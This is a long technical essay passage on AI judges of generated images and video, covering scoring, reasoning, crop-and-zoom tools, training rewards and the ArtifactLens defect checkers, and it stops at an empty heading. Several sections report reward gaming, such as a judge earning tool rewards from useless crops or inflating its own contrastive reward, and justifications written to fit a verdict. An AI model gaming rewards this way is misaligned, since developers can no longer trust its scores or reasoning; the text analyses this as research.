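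The benchmark converts these marks to 0, 60 and 100 points, which also affects rankings. An image with one excellent mark and one failure averages 50, while an image with two passes averages 60. If a pass were worth 50 points, the two images would tie.

The benchmark then averages the item scores within each of 23 subgroups, the subgroup scores within each of five main groups, and the main group scores into a total. An item's weight therefore depends on how many others apply. Suppose anatomy is one of two applicable items in its subgroup, that subgroup is one of four in its main group, and all five main groups apply. Failing anatomy instead of passing it would lower the total by 60 / (2 × 4 × 5), or 1.5 points out of 100. A filter for malformed hands should use the anatomy score rather than the total.

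Li and colleagues ranked 18 image generators twice, once by Q-Judger's scores and once by senior experts' ratings. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical order, was 0.92 for Chinese prompts and 0.90 for English ones. This is strong evidence that Q-Judger can rank generators, but weaker evidence that it scores single images accurately, because errors on individual images can cancel out over 1,000 prompts.

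Q-Judger often flags anatomy errors. With Chinese prompts, the best generator scored 20.9 out of 100 on that item. A bare pass earns 60, so at least 65% of the generator's images must have failed where the item applied. This could mean that generators still draw many bodies badly, that Q-Judger raises many false alarms, or both. Telling these explanations apart would require Q-Judger's recall and specificity on the item, because the rank correlations can't distinguish them.

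### Instructions gain more reliably than fine detail

A judge that reasons before scoring uses the same image tokens as one that scores directly, so reasoning can't add visual information. It can help the judge keep track of each part of the prompt, compare what it has detected with what the prompt requires, and work out what should have happened. Bai and colleagues left TRM's vision encoder unchanged during training, so TRM could only learn to use the encoder's output better.

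If this is right, reasoning should help more with instructions than with fine detail. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026), which shares its first author with the TRM study, partly tests this. Its EditReward-Compass benchmark has 2,251 pairs of edited images, and five experts had to agree on the better image in each pair. The researchers ran six Qwen models on it with thinking off and on. "Instructions" means whether the edit did what was asked, "consistency" means whether everything else stayed the same, and "quality" means whether the result is free of distortion and artifacts.

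| Model | Instructions | Consistency | Quality | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 41.6 → 42.2% | 32.8 → 28.0% | 25.0 → 44.7% | 38.1 → 38.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58.5 → 76.2% | 45.2 → 48.6% | 37.2 → 49.0% | 53.5 → 66.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 73.2 → 76.7% | 58.5 → 56.4% | 53.8 → 58.8% | 66.9 → 70.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 72.8 → 80.7% | 54.8 → 50.7% | 42.1 → 56.1% | 63.2 → 70.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 71.5 → 79.6% | 49.7 → 56.6% | 41.8 → 57.4% | 63.3 → 71.8% |
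| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.2 → 79.2% | 45.6 → 53.0% | 43.4 → 56.1% | 60.0 → 70.5% |

Thinking improved overall accuracy for every model. For Qwen3.5-9B, the overall gain is 9.83 points in the paper's text but 13.3 points when calculated from its table.

The results for instructions and consistency fit the prediction. Thinking raised accuracy on instructions in all six models, by an average of 8 points. Accuracy on consistency, which requires comparing small details across two images, fell in three models and rose by only 1 point on average.

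Quality fits the pattern less well, because accuracy rose by 13 points on average with thinking. Without thinking, five of the six models scored below the 50% expected from random guessing, probably because they often gave both images the same score and the benchmark counted ties as errors. Thinking could then raise accuracy simply by producing fewer ties, as training did for TRM. Even with thinking, the models reached only 45 to 59% on quality. The quality group is also small, since the overall averages imply only about 148 pairs.

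Giving a judge better instructions can help as much as having it reason first. Replacing an older judging prompt with the researchers' own, more detailed scoring guide raised Qwen3-VL-8B's overall accuracy from 34% to 47%.

Reasoning mostly didn't improve visual perception in tests outside judging either. *Visual Room 2.0* (2025) compared ordinary and thinking versions of Qwen3-VL at four sizes, and the thinking versions averaged 1.6 points lower on perception. In *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (2026), thinking clearly helped models explain why an illusion works, but its effect on detecting and describing illusions was inconsistent, and Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 got worse. *ViThinker* (2026) found that reasoning only in text lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's results on vision-heavy tests by 3.2%. The SalArt-VQA results for Qwen3-VL's thinking versions fit this pattern.

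Thinking did help every model in *VisRes Bench* (2025) at all three levels of difficulty, and open models that had been near chance clearly improved. The largest gains came on puzzles that require reasoning about a single visual attribute. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found gains on some spatial tasks, though exact answers remained unreliable. Reasoning may therefore help a judge check an object's position, such as where the chalkboard stands, even if it does little to help the judge inspect a fine detail like the join between two fingers.

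### Reasons written to fit a verdict

A model can settle on a verdict first and then find reasons for it, so a written analysis may not be the cause of the score. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used this order deliberately to create training data in *RationalRewards*. They gave a larger model two images, told it which one people had preferred and asked it to justify that choice. They then showed the model its justification without the human preference, and kept the text only if the model picked the same winner. About 72% of the justifications passed. They trained a smaller judge to write such justifications without being told which image people had preferred.

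The researchers describe this filter as removing hallucinated reasons, but it mainly tests whether a reason supports the image people preferred. "Image B has distorted text" could pass whenever people preferred image A, even if the text in B is perfectly legible. In the barista example, a judge could learn to report a flawed hand in whichever picture people liked less.

The method still produces better verdicts. Training on justifications written to fit the correct answer raised the accuracy of the judge built on Qwen3-VL-8B from 59.4% to 64.2% on MMRB2. Training on analyses the larger model wrote without seeing the answer lowered accuracy to 57.4%, presumably because they often supported the wrong image.

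UnifiedReward-Think has a related weakness. Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that models can write plausible reasoning and then reach the answer by a shortcut, so their judge scores each image on several aspects and adds up the scores. They argue that a correct verdict is then evidence that the reasoning behind it is sound. But a judge choosing between two images would be right about half the time even if it invented every aspect score, and training would reinforce the invented scores whenever the verdict was correct.

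*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) measured this more directly, on a different visual judgement. Training that rewarded only the final answer made the models' reasons 6.1 percentage points more faithful to the image than they were without training. Training on explanations from a stronger model grounded the reasons even better. The researchers warn that rewarding only answers can reinforce reasons the image doesn't support.

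A fairer test compares a model's reasons with an independent account of the image. The *NTIRE 2026 The 3rd Restore Any Image Model (RAIM) Challenge* (2026), a competition in judging photographs, measured how closely each competing model's wording matched an expert's, but gave no credit if the model had picked the wrong image. A model could still get credit for false reasons if it had picked the right image, so the organizers also had a language model check whether the reasons agreed with the expert's in meaning, whichever image the competing model had picked.

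## Letting the judge crop and zoom

Cropping and zooming gives the judge new image tokens, which a longer written analysis does not. This could help with fine details, but only if the judge crops the right part of the image.

### The loop

Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-Thinker*, describe a judge that alternates between reasoning, calling a tool and reading the result. With the picture of the barista holding up three fingers, such a judge would go through these steps:

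1. It views the whole image and forms a first opinion.
2. It names a doubt, for example that the raised hand might have an extra finger.
3. It writes a tool call with the image's name and the coordinates of a box around the hand.
4. A program cuts out the box, enlarges it and adds it to the conversation as a new image.
5. The judge revises its opinion and, if it still has doubts, asks for another crop.
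6. It stops and gives its verdict.

The box is four numbers that the language model writes as text. In *ARM-Thinker* they run from 0 to 1,000 along each side, whatever the image's size, so a box from 620 to 700 across covers 8% of the width. The program enlarges any box less than 28 pixels wide or high, and it can double the size of very small crops.

*Zoom-IQA* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained its judge on examples with at most one crop. The first turn ends with a provisional rating and a choice between "crop" and "final". In the second turn, the model gets the original image, the crop and its own earlier reasoning, and has to explain whether the crop raised, lowered or confirmed the rating. A developer can therefore see how often the rating changes after a crop, but not whether the crop's content caused the change.

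### What the extra tokens add

Suppose each image token covers 28 × 28 pixels and the picture is 1,008 × 1,008 pixels, so it takes 36 × 36, or 1,296 tokens. A hand that measures 84 × 84 pixels gets about 3 × 3, or 9 tokens. If the program crops the hand and enlarges it fourfold in each direction, the crop is 336 pixels wide and gets 12 × 12, or 144 tokens, which adds 11% to the total. Enlarging the whole picture fourfold in each direction would also give the hand 144 tokens, but the picture would take 20,736.

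Whether the 144 tokens carry new information depends on where the pixels come from. If the original file is 4,032 pixels wide and the model shrank it to fit its input limit, the hand is 336 pixels wide in the original, and a crop from that file recovers them all. *ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from photography. A 45-megapixel photo would take about 44,000 tokens at 32 by 32 pixels each, so models shrink it. At the 3.8-megapixel limit of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, a detail 50 pixels wide shrinks to about 15 pixels.

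If the file is only 1,008 pixels wide, the hand is just 84 pixels across, and the program enlarges it by interpolation. The crop can't reveal a gap between two fingers that is missing from the file. It may still help, because each token covers 7 by 7 original pixels instead of 28 by 28, and because the crop leaves out surroundings that suggest an answer.

Generated images are often about one megapixel, well under Haiku 5.5's limit. A model with that limit receives every pixel before it zooms, so gains measured on huge photographs probably overstate what zooming adds for a typical generated image. Zooming should help more when the generator makes larger images, or when the developer shrinks them to save tokens but crops from the original files.

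### Tiles, detectors and chosen crops

The simplest way to place crops is to cut every image into the same grid of tiles. Nine tiles, each enlarged to the size of the original, would give the hand in the example about 81 tokens, but they would add 11,664 tokens. Tiles cover the whole image, including regions nobody thought to check, but a hand may be split between tiles unless they overlap.

A detector can place the crops instead, as in ArtifactLens, which crops around each person. This uses fewer tokens when there are few people, but it doesn't help with objects that the detector misses or wasn't designed to find. A judge that chooses its own crops can inspect any part of the image, such as a shop sign or a reflection. But it has to pick out a region as suspicious before zooming in, and a judge biased toward seeing five fingers on every hand may never zoom in on a hand with the wrong number.

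Letting the judge choose where to crop seems to work better than using a fixed crop. When Liang and colleagues replaced their judge's choices with a crop from the centre of the image, the correlation between its scores and human ratings fell from 0.938 to 0.898 on the photo collection the judge was trained on, and from 0.797 to 0.743 on another. They did not compare its choices with tiles or a detector.

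A judge should probably leave some room around the target when it crops. In *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum*, Helm and Gurevych (2026) built a test from grids of photographs of blueberry muffins and chihuahuas, which look alike from a distance. In one task, the model has to say which of the two a given cell shows. Across eight models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 with how much of the cell the crop covered, but only 0.43 with how much of the crop the cell filled. Mini-o3, an open zooming model, made the tightest crops, which covered 65% of the target on average, and answered 77% of the questions correctly. One model with looser crops covered 90% and answered 88% correctly. There must be a limit to how loose a crop can usefully be, since doubling the width of the box halves the magnification.

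In the other task, the model has to find the only muffin in a grid of chihuahuas. This is closer to judging, because a judge isn't told where the flaw is. On 16 by 16 grids, the best model found the muffin 34% of the time. When asked about a named cell, the same model was right 78% of the time, though guessing would be right half the time. Mini-o3 found the muffin in only 20% of the grids, even though it could zoom up to 32 times. So a judge that zooms well when asked about a specific part, such as the left hand, may still search badly when asked whether anything is wrong. A checklist could help by turning the open search into a series of named targets.

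### From V* to the models of 2026

Zooming by language models goes back to V* (Penghao Wu and Saining Xie, 2024), a method in which a model searches a large photo for the objects it needs to answer a question. Wu and Xie also released a benchmark of such questions. *Q-Probe* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, with introducing "thinking with images", where the model decides to crop and zoom as part of its reasoning. Many general models now have this ability, and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL has a set format for requesting a zoom.

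*Learning Where to Look* (2026) lists scores on the V* benchmark that rise from 75% for Wu and Xie's own system to 91% for Qwen3.5-397B, or 96% when it can run code on the image. ZwZ-8B, which learned from close-ups during training but processes each image only once when used, also scores 91%. The best zooming model of its size scores 93% on V* but slightly lower than ZwZ-8B on a test with even larger images. Training can therefore give a model some of the benefit of zooming without the extra steps.

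Models now score so high on V* that it is of little use for studying the errors they still make. Lin and colleagues made a harder test from photos of 21 to 120 megapixels. Each photo comes in three versions that differ only in one small object, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for all three. In one set, a woman holds up a smartphone, a calculator or a TV remote as if taking a picture. Claude Haiku 5.5 called the remote a smartphone even with a zoom tool and its highest thinking level. Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so larger ones may do better, but the error shows that zooming in doesn't always stop a model from naming the object that would usually fit the scene.

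### Why training can make a model stop zooming

Models that have not been trained to use a zoom tool often do worse when they have one. Helm and Gurevych found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 58% without the tool and 13% with it on four benchmarks of large images. Ding and colleagues measured a smaller drop for the same model on V*, from 75% to 50%.

This becomes a problem when training rewards only correct answers. Suppose the model answers a question eight times and zooms in on the image in four of those attempts. It gets one of the four right with zooming and three of the four right without it. GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1, so the attempts with zooming average −0.5 and the others average +0.5. Training then makes the model zoom less often before it has learned to do it well.

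Helm and Gurevych found that a model trained on accuracy alone nearly stopped zooming, even though it had already learned to zoom from examples. Early in this training, it used the zoom tool in 60 to 90% of its attempts. That share began to fall about a third of the way through and ended near zero.

More practice before this stage can prevent the collapse. Mini-o3's developers first trained it on many worked examples and then didn't need to reward it for zooming. Developers can instead reward the model for using the tool, at least until it is good at it. Either way, training should update the model only on text it wrote. *VERLTOOL* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers usually exclude the tool's output from the update because text or images from outside the model can make training unstable.

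### ARM-Thinker

Ding and colleagues' ARM-Thinker, from December 2025, combines worked examples with a tool reward. It judges answers about images and documents, not generated images. A typical task is to decide which of two descriptions of an object in a photo is correct. The results are relevant because the judge has to check a claim against a small part of an image, but they do not show that it can find flaws in generated images, such as a sixth finger.

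The judge has one tool that crops and enlarges part of an image, two that fetch pages from a long document, and 19 simple checkers that test whether an answer follows instructions, such as a word limit.

For general judging, Ding and colleagues used about 40,000 examples from LLaVA-Critic, an existing set of preferences between answers. They added about 4,000 questions that call for zooming, 1,000 about documents and 1,000 about following instructions. Most of the added questions came with only a correct answer, so GPT-4o-mini wrote a similar but flawed answer to pair with it. The researchers dropped questions that their starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, got right in all five attempts. Stronger models then produced worked examples with tool calls, and the researchers kept those with a correct verdict and successful calls. These examples are demonstrations of tool use, although the researchers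 say that ARM-Thinker learned to use tools without demonstrations.

After fine-tuning on them, the model went through two stages of GRPO. The first encourages it to try the tools:

reward = R_format + R_try, if it calls at least one tool

Without a call, it gets only R_format, for laying out its response correctly. The second stage depends on the verdict as well.

| Verdict | Tool use | Reward |
|---|---|---|
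| Wrong | At least one call | R_format + R_try |
| Right | No successful call | R_format + R_accuracy |
| Right | At least one successful call | R_format + R_accuracy + R_success |

Ding and colleagues describe R_success as a bonus for calls that contribute to a correct verdict, but the formula requires only that a call worked and that the verdict was right. A judge could crop an empty wall, guess which of two answers is better, and receive the full reward half the time.

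ARMBench-VL, built to test the judge, has 1,499 questions: 550 on fine details in large images, 460 on long documents and 489 on whether an answer follows its instructions. For the first two groups, a large Qwen model lengthened the original answers and wrote wrong ones in the same style, so that length and tone would not reveal which answer was correct. The table also includes two existing benchmarks for judges.

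| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ARM-Thinker | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ARMBench-VL, fine details | 51.8% | 67.6% | 61.8% |
| ARMBench-VL, long documents | 41.1% | 52.4% | 58.7% |
| ARMBench-VL, instructions | 45.4% | 73.8% | 69.5% |
| ARMBench-VL, average | 46.1% | 64.6% | 63.3% |
| VL-RewardBench | 50.1% | 67.8% | 65.8% |
| RewardBench 2, text only | 47.1% | 59.6% | 65.5% |

Most of the improvement is there even when the judge uses no tools. With its tools switched off, ARM-Thinker scored 59.2% on ARMBench-VL, keeping 13.1 of the 18.5 points it had gained. The tools, which include the page finder and text checkers as well as zoom, added the other 5.4 points. On V*, where zooming is the relevant tool, using tools raised the score from 82.2% to 86.4%. Helm and Gurevych found much the same with their own models. Training without any zoom tool accounted for about 15 of the 18.6 points that earlier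 zooming models had gained over Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Ding and colleagues also compared rewards. With a reward for accuracy and format alone, the judge made about 0.7 tool calls per question and reached 77.5% accuracy. A fixed bonus for every answer that used a tool raised tool use to about 1.15 calls per question, but accuracy only to 78.5%. The two-stage reward gave the highest accuracy with slightly fewer calls, about 1.12. Under the first reward, the judge kept using tools, probably because the model had already seen worked examples, but it used them less than was useful.

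### Rewarding the right crop

Rewarding a model for zooming does not teach it where to zoom. *Learning Where to Look* found that in about 74% of Qwen3-VL-8B's errors on V*, the crop did not show what the model needed to answer. After training with a bonus for tool use, the model made fewer errors, but about 79% of those that remained had the same cause. The model was also much less certain when it wrote the crop's coordinates than when it wrote its reasoning.

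The paper's remedy is to score each crop separately. The model tries several crops from the same point in its reasoning. A second model, given the correct answer, rates each crop −1 if it lacks the evidence, 0 if it shows part of it and +1 if it shows enough. Training applies this score only to the words and numbers that specified the crop, and rewards the rest of the response for its outcome. A good crop gets credit even if the model misreads it, and a bad crop gets none when the model happens to guess correctly. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy was about 3 points higher on each of three benchmarks with this method than with a plain tool bonus. A developer training an image judge this way would need to know where the flaws are, which benchmarks such as SalArt-VQA mark with boxes.

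Helm and Gurevych's method needs no such labels. When the model has zoomed and answered correctly, a program shifts the box so that it only partly overlaps the original, or misses it altogether. The model then calculates how probable its own follow-up text would be after each crop. If the probability is p after the real crop and q after the shifted one, the basic reward is

ln(2p / (p + q))

This is zero if the shifted crop would have worked just as well, about 0.29 if the text is twice as probable after the real crop as after the shifted one, and at most 0.69. In practice, Helm and Gurevych calculate it word by word and limit the influence of outliers.

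The contrastive reward improved only slightly on simpler rewards. After a further round of training on accuracy alone, the model that started with it averaged 77.1% on the four benchmarks, compared with 75.9% for one that started with a plain bonus for zooming and answering correctly. On the grids of muffins and chihuahuas, the plain bonus did as well or better. The model can also game the contrastive reward, because it writes the text that determines the reward. When the shifted crops were too easy to tell apart from the real ones, the model learned to write longer follow-ups and repeat its earlier wording.

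Neither method ensures that the model uses the crop it receives. Lin and colleagues address this by training on sets of photos like the one with the smartphone, the calculator and the remote. They compare each attempt only with other attempts at the same version, then increase the reward signal when the model is also getting the other versions right. A model that always says "smartphone" is right on one version and wrong on the other two. All its attempts at any one version get the same reward, so the guess gets an advantage of zero. If GRPO pooled the attempts at all three versions, each correct guess would get an advantage of +1.41.

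With this method, a 9-billion-parameter model got 63.3% of the sets entirely right, compared with 59.3% for GRPO on each version separately and 52.6% for pooling. A developer could train an image judge the same way on pairs of pictures that differ only in whether a hand has five fingers or six, so that a judge that always answered "no flaw" would get no reward.

### Judges of generated video and images

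*VR-Thinker* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the loop to generated video. Its judge compares two videos and requests more frames instead of zooming in. Each frame takes about 500 tokens, so the judge starts with eight frames, or about 4,000 tokens. It would miss a hand that melts briefly between two of them. If those frames aren't enough for a confident verdict, the judge requests particular frames, writes a short summary of what they show and gives a provisional verdict. The requested frames drop out of its memory after a set number of rounds but the summaries stay, which keeps the token count roughly stable.

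The training reward covers the overall verdict and separate verdicts on several aspects of the videos. Each verdict can be the first video, the second or a tie. With three aspects, random guessing would get all four verdicts right once in 81 tries, compared with once in three for the overall verdict alone. Another part of the reward is for improvement from one provisional verdict to the next. The total is the final accuracy minus the initial accuracy, so a judge that is right from the start gets nothing from this part, while one that corrects a wrong first verdict is rewarded. This encourages the judge to look again, but it could also encourage a careless first answer.

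The last part keeps the judge from relying on text alone. Suppose the developers want half of all attempts to fetch frames, and only two of eight do. Each of those two gets a bonus of 0.25, the difference between the target of one half and the actual one quarter. The bonus shrinks as fetching becomes more common and disappears at the target, so it does not push the judge to fetch frames every time.

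VR-Thinker agreed with human preferences on 82.3% of the pairs in the video part of GenAI-Bench, excluding ties, compared with 80.4% for UnifiedReward-Think, which reasons only in text. The gap was wider for the longest tenth of the videos (81.4% against 76.4%), where fetching frames should help most. The two judges had different training data, so fetching frames may not explain the whole difference. But VR-Thinker's accuracy dropped clearly when Wang, Liu and colleagues replaced the frames it requested with random ones.

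For still images, the closest equivalent is Zoom-IQA, a model for rating image quality that Liang and colleagues trained on photographs and published in January 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about 7,000 worked examples, and the researchers discarded those where the answer hardly changed when they withheld the image. They then trained the model using GRPO, with rewards for a correct format, an accurate score and the right ranking of images, but no separate reward for cropping.

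Zoom-IQA was also tested on AGIQA, a collection of generated images that people rated for quality. The table shows how closely the scores from Zoom-IQA and Q-Insight, a reasoning judge without zoom, correlated with those ratings.

| Collection | Q-Insight | Zoom-IQA |
|---|---:|---:|
| KonIQ (photographs) | 0.918 | 0.938 |
| LIVE-Wild (photographs) | 0.870 | 0.887 |
| AGIQA (generated images) | 0.816 | 0.816 |

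Zooming came with a small advantage on photographs and none on generated images. The training data may be part of the reason, since it included blur, noise and bad lighting but no malformed hands. The crops were also large, covering about 36% of the image on average. Enlarging such a crop to the size of the original magnifies it only about 1.7 times in each direction, so a hand with 9 tokens would get about 25 instead of 144. An overall quality rating is also a poor test of zooming, since one bad hand may barely change it.

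Training a judge to zoom can also cause false alarms. Li, Li and colleagues found that if the crops in the training examples always show defects, the judge learns to associate zooming with low quality and marks down sound images as well. A judge may also mistake the normal background blur in a portrait for a defect when it sees only a crop of the background. They trained their own judge, Q-Probe, on examples that also included crops of sharp subjects and naturally blurred backgrounds, with no penalty for either. A zooming judge for generated images would need the same kind of examples, such as close-ups of well-formed hands and of fingers that are hidden behind a cup rather than missing.

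## Separate checkers for each kind of defect

ArtifactLens fixes the questions and crops in advance, so the model doesn't have to search, unlike a judge that chooses its own crops. In February 2026, Burgess and colleagues tested it on five collections of generated images of people, which makes it the most direct evidence of how closer inspection affects the detection of flaws such as malformed hands. The system changes only the VLM's inputs, not its weights.

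### One picture, many questions

Suppose the picture shows a barista handing a cup to a customer. The system runs one checker for each kind of defect in the collection's labels, such as "extra arm", "missing foot" or "deformed hand". Each checker goes through the same steps:

1. Grounding DINO, a program that finds objects from a text description, draws boxes around the relevant regions. It looks for hands if the defect concerns hands, for faces if it concerns faces, and otherwise for whole people.
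2. The system widens each box, adding 15% of its width on each side for a person, 25% for a face and 50% for a hand. It does the same vertically.
3. The VLM receives one crop together with the whole picture and answers 1 or 0 for that defect alone.
4. If any crop gets a 1, the checker raises an alarm. A single alarm from any checker flags the picture.

Small crops suit this task because most flaws are small. Sheng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AGIDefect-4K*, had annotators outline the flaws in 3,000 generated images, and more than 85% of the outlined regions covered less than 5% of the picture. The hand crops have wide margins, though, because doubling the width and height of the box around a hand leaves the original box filling only a quarter of the crop.

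Checking each kind of defect separately takes many calls. HAD, one of the five collections, has 14 kinds of defect, so a picture of two people, with two crops per checker, needs 28 calls. Each call includes ten example images as well as the crop and the original, so the VLM processes at least 336 images to judge one picture.

### Examples and instructions for each checker

The ten examples come from a pool of up to 5,000 labelled images, 500 of which Burgess and colleagues set aside for validation. For each new picture, the system retrieves similar images using CLIP, a model that turns images into vectors, placing similar images close together. It then pairs each flawed image with a similar one that lacks the flaw. If two pictures of a waving woman differ mainly in her hand, the pair shows the VLM what "deformed hand" means.

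Most of the benefit of examples comes from having any at all. For a single judge without crops or rewritten instructions, average F1 across four closed models rose from 0.305 to 0.621 with ten random examples. Choosing similar images instead raised it to 0.649, and arranging them in matched pairs raised it to 0.684.

A language model also rewrites each checker's instructions and keeps the versions that do best on the validation images. Without further guidance, the model told the judge in 96% of the instructions to flag only flaws it was sure of, and none of the instructions favoured catching more flaws. Burgess and colleagues therefore drew a confidence threshold between 0 and 100% for each new instruction and asked the language model to write for that threshold. With these thresholds, 74% of the instructions favoured catching more flaws. For Gemini 2.5 Pro as a single judge, average F1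 rose from 0.687 to 0.780.

The checkers' training makes their individual alarms hard to interpret. An arm checker's examples of good arms come only from images with no labelled defects, so its training never includes a good arm next to a deformed hand. It could learn to raise an alarm whenever a body looks odd. This does no harm if an alarm from any checker is enough to flag the image, but an editing model that used the alarms to choose what to repair could fix the wrong part. Burgess and colleagues measured only whether the system flagged the right images.

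### Results on five collections

The table compares the VLMs on their own with the same models inside ArtifactLens, and with two detectors built for this task. One is HADM, an object detector for defects in human figures. *MagicMirror* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the other, MagicAssessor, a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on about 340,000 labelled images. The last column is an estimate of the share of unflawed images that each system flags, based on the system's average precision, its average recall and the average share of flawed images (68%).

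| Judge | F1 | Precision | Recall | Sound images flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flags everything | 0.81 | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 81.7% | 43.5% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in ArtifactLens | 0.817 | 75.5% | 90.6% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 0.217 | 80.7% | 13.5% | 7% |
| GPT-4o in ArtifactLens | 0.802 | 76.6% | 86.5% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.017 | 64.6% | 0.9% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B in ArtifactLens | 0.501 | 78.0% | 37.6% | 22% |
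| MagicAssessor | 0.754 | 80.8% | 72.0% | 36% |
| HADM | 0.758 | 77.3% | 75.9% | 47% |

Recall rises sharply and precision hardly falls, but precision can stay high on these collections because most of the images are flawed. By this estimate, ArtifactLens with Gemini 2.5 Pro flags about 61% of the flawless images, three times as many as Gemini alone. Its F1 is only 0.01 higher than that of a judge that flags every image, and GPT-4o's is slightly lower than that judge's.

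F1 encourages this behaviour. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that if a classifier gives every item the same score, and so can't tell them apart, its expected F1 is highest when it flags them all. Classifiers with similar F1 scores can also make very different errors. In Wang, Hu and colleagues' results, one version of MagicAssessor had an F1 of 0.70, with 64% recall and 78% precision. Another, trained without balancing the kinds of defect, scored 0.69, with 97% recall and 53% precision. About half of their images are flawed, so the first version would flag roughly 18% of the unflawed images and the second 84%.

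The comparison with the specialist detectors also favours ArtifactLens, because it takes labelled examples from each collection it is tested on. On the HAD collection, HADM, which was trained on HAD's training images, scored 0.865 and ArtifactLens scored 0.840. On MagicBench, which matches MagicAssessor's training data, ArtifactLens scored 0.849 and MagicAssessor scored 0.754. ArtifactLens has a clearer advantage in needing far fewer labels. Its average F1 was still 0.744 with 400 labelled images.

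Burgess and colleagues suggest that their best systems compare well with people, whose majority verdict on hand defects had a recall of only 62% and a precision of 81%, for an F1 of 0.701. Pairs of people agreed with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The study gives no model's score on the same images, and ArtifactLens could learn from examples how strictly the original annotators labelled, so these figures do not show that it detects hand defects better than people do.

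How strictly the annotators labelled images matters a good deal. In AIGC-HA, another of the five collections, the second most common label is a missing ear, applied to 21% of images. No model could infer from a short instruction when the annotators would count an ear as missing.

### What the ablation can and cannot separate

To find out which parts matter, Burgess and colleagues removed them and measured F1 on MagicBench.

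| Setup | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full system | 0.849 | 0.817 | 0.795 | 0.611 |
| Without separate checkers | 0.834 | 0.742 | 0.723 | 0.615 |
| Without examples | 0.800 | 0.358 | 0.756 | 0.147 |
| Without rewritten instructions | 0.846 | 0.819 | 0.733 | 0.633 |
| Separate checkers only | 0.733 | 0.271 | 0.527 | 0.165 |
| None of these | 0.579 | 0.173 | 0.389 | 0.080 |

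Burgess and colleagues report an average loss of 0.05 without the separate checkers and 0.27 without the examples, though the scores in the table give losses of 0.04 and 0.25. Either way, a single well-prompted judge gets most of the benefit, and they recommend it to anyone who wants a cheaper system.

The average effect of the examples is unrepresentative, because without them the two GPT models lose about 0.46 and the two Gemini models less than 0.05. The Gemini models seem to get much the same benefit from examples as from rewritten instructions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing either lowers the result by 0.04 to 0.06, but removing both lowers it by 0.27. Rewritten instructions barely help GPT-4o, which does much worse without the examples.

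The checkers matter more when the model has no other help. The number of questions may contribute, as well as the crops and the narrower questions. A model that answers 14 questions has 14 chances to flag a defect, which would increase recall even if it saw nothing new. Separating these effects would take one run that asks the same questions about the whole picture and another that gives a single judge all the crops. Burgess and colleagues report neither, so the crops' own contribution is unknown.

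Work on text judges suggests that narrower questions help on their own. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that language models judged written answers more accurately when they considered one criterion at a time instead of a whole checklist. However, the test favours this method. It includes only criteria on which four models disagreed when reading the whole checklist, and its easier part consists of those on which the same models agreed once they considered each criterion separately.

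Splitting the task can increase the cost by less than it increases the number of requests. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) also studied text judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. For two of those judges, asking about one criterion at a time took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much. The cost may rise more for an image judge, because every request has to include the pictures again.

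### How much of the gain is a lower threshold

Recall and false alarms both rose sharply in ArtifactLens, as they would if the models had simply become more willing to flag. A measure from psychology can separate willingness from perception. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* uses it to compare models with people. Sensitivity, written d′, is

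d′ = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. In this model, a lower threshold raises both terms equally and leaves d′ unchanged. Sensitivity increases only if the judge gets better at telling flawed images from sound ones.

The estimated false-alarm rates imply that ArtifactLens raised d′ from about 0.66 to 1.03 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.39 to 0.97 for GPT-4o. The models therefore got better at the task, though some of the improvement may consist of learning the annotators' definitions. Moving only the threshold, to reach the same false-alarm rates, would have raised recall to about 83% for Gemini and 70% for GPT-4o, which is about 40 of the 47 points that Gemini gained and 56 of GPT-4o's 73. These figures are rough because they treat five different collections as one, but they suggest that a high threshold for reporting flaws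 caused most of the misses that ArtifactLens removed. This fits Zhang and colleagues' observation that GPT-5.4 can sometimes pick out the right region or description of a flaw while answering that the image has none.

A d′ of 1 is still low. If a judge with Gemini's improved d′ were set to wrongly flag only 5% of unflawed images, it would catch about 27% of the flawed ones.

Lowering the threshold also does little for a model that can't distinguish flawed images from sound ones. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL caught 13% of flawed images, compared with 36% for the 7-billion-parameter version, and they suggest that larger models are more conservative. But only 55 to 57% of the images each version flagged were actually flawed, in a test where about half of all images probably were. Flagging more images would therefore add false alarms almost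 as fast as it caught flaws.

Newer models can still have badly placed thresholds. In the portrait study, Claude Fable 5 had the highest sensitivity of the 19 models, at 3.41, against about 2.4 for young adults. It recognized every generated portrait but also labelled 23% of the real photographs as generated. GPT-5.6 Sol leaned towards calling portraits real. When the researchers changed the four labelled examples in the prompt, about a quarter of the answers changed at least once across six runs, although some of that was normal variation between runs. A developer who replaces a checker's examples should measure its false alarms again.

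### How false alarms add up

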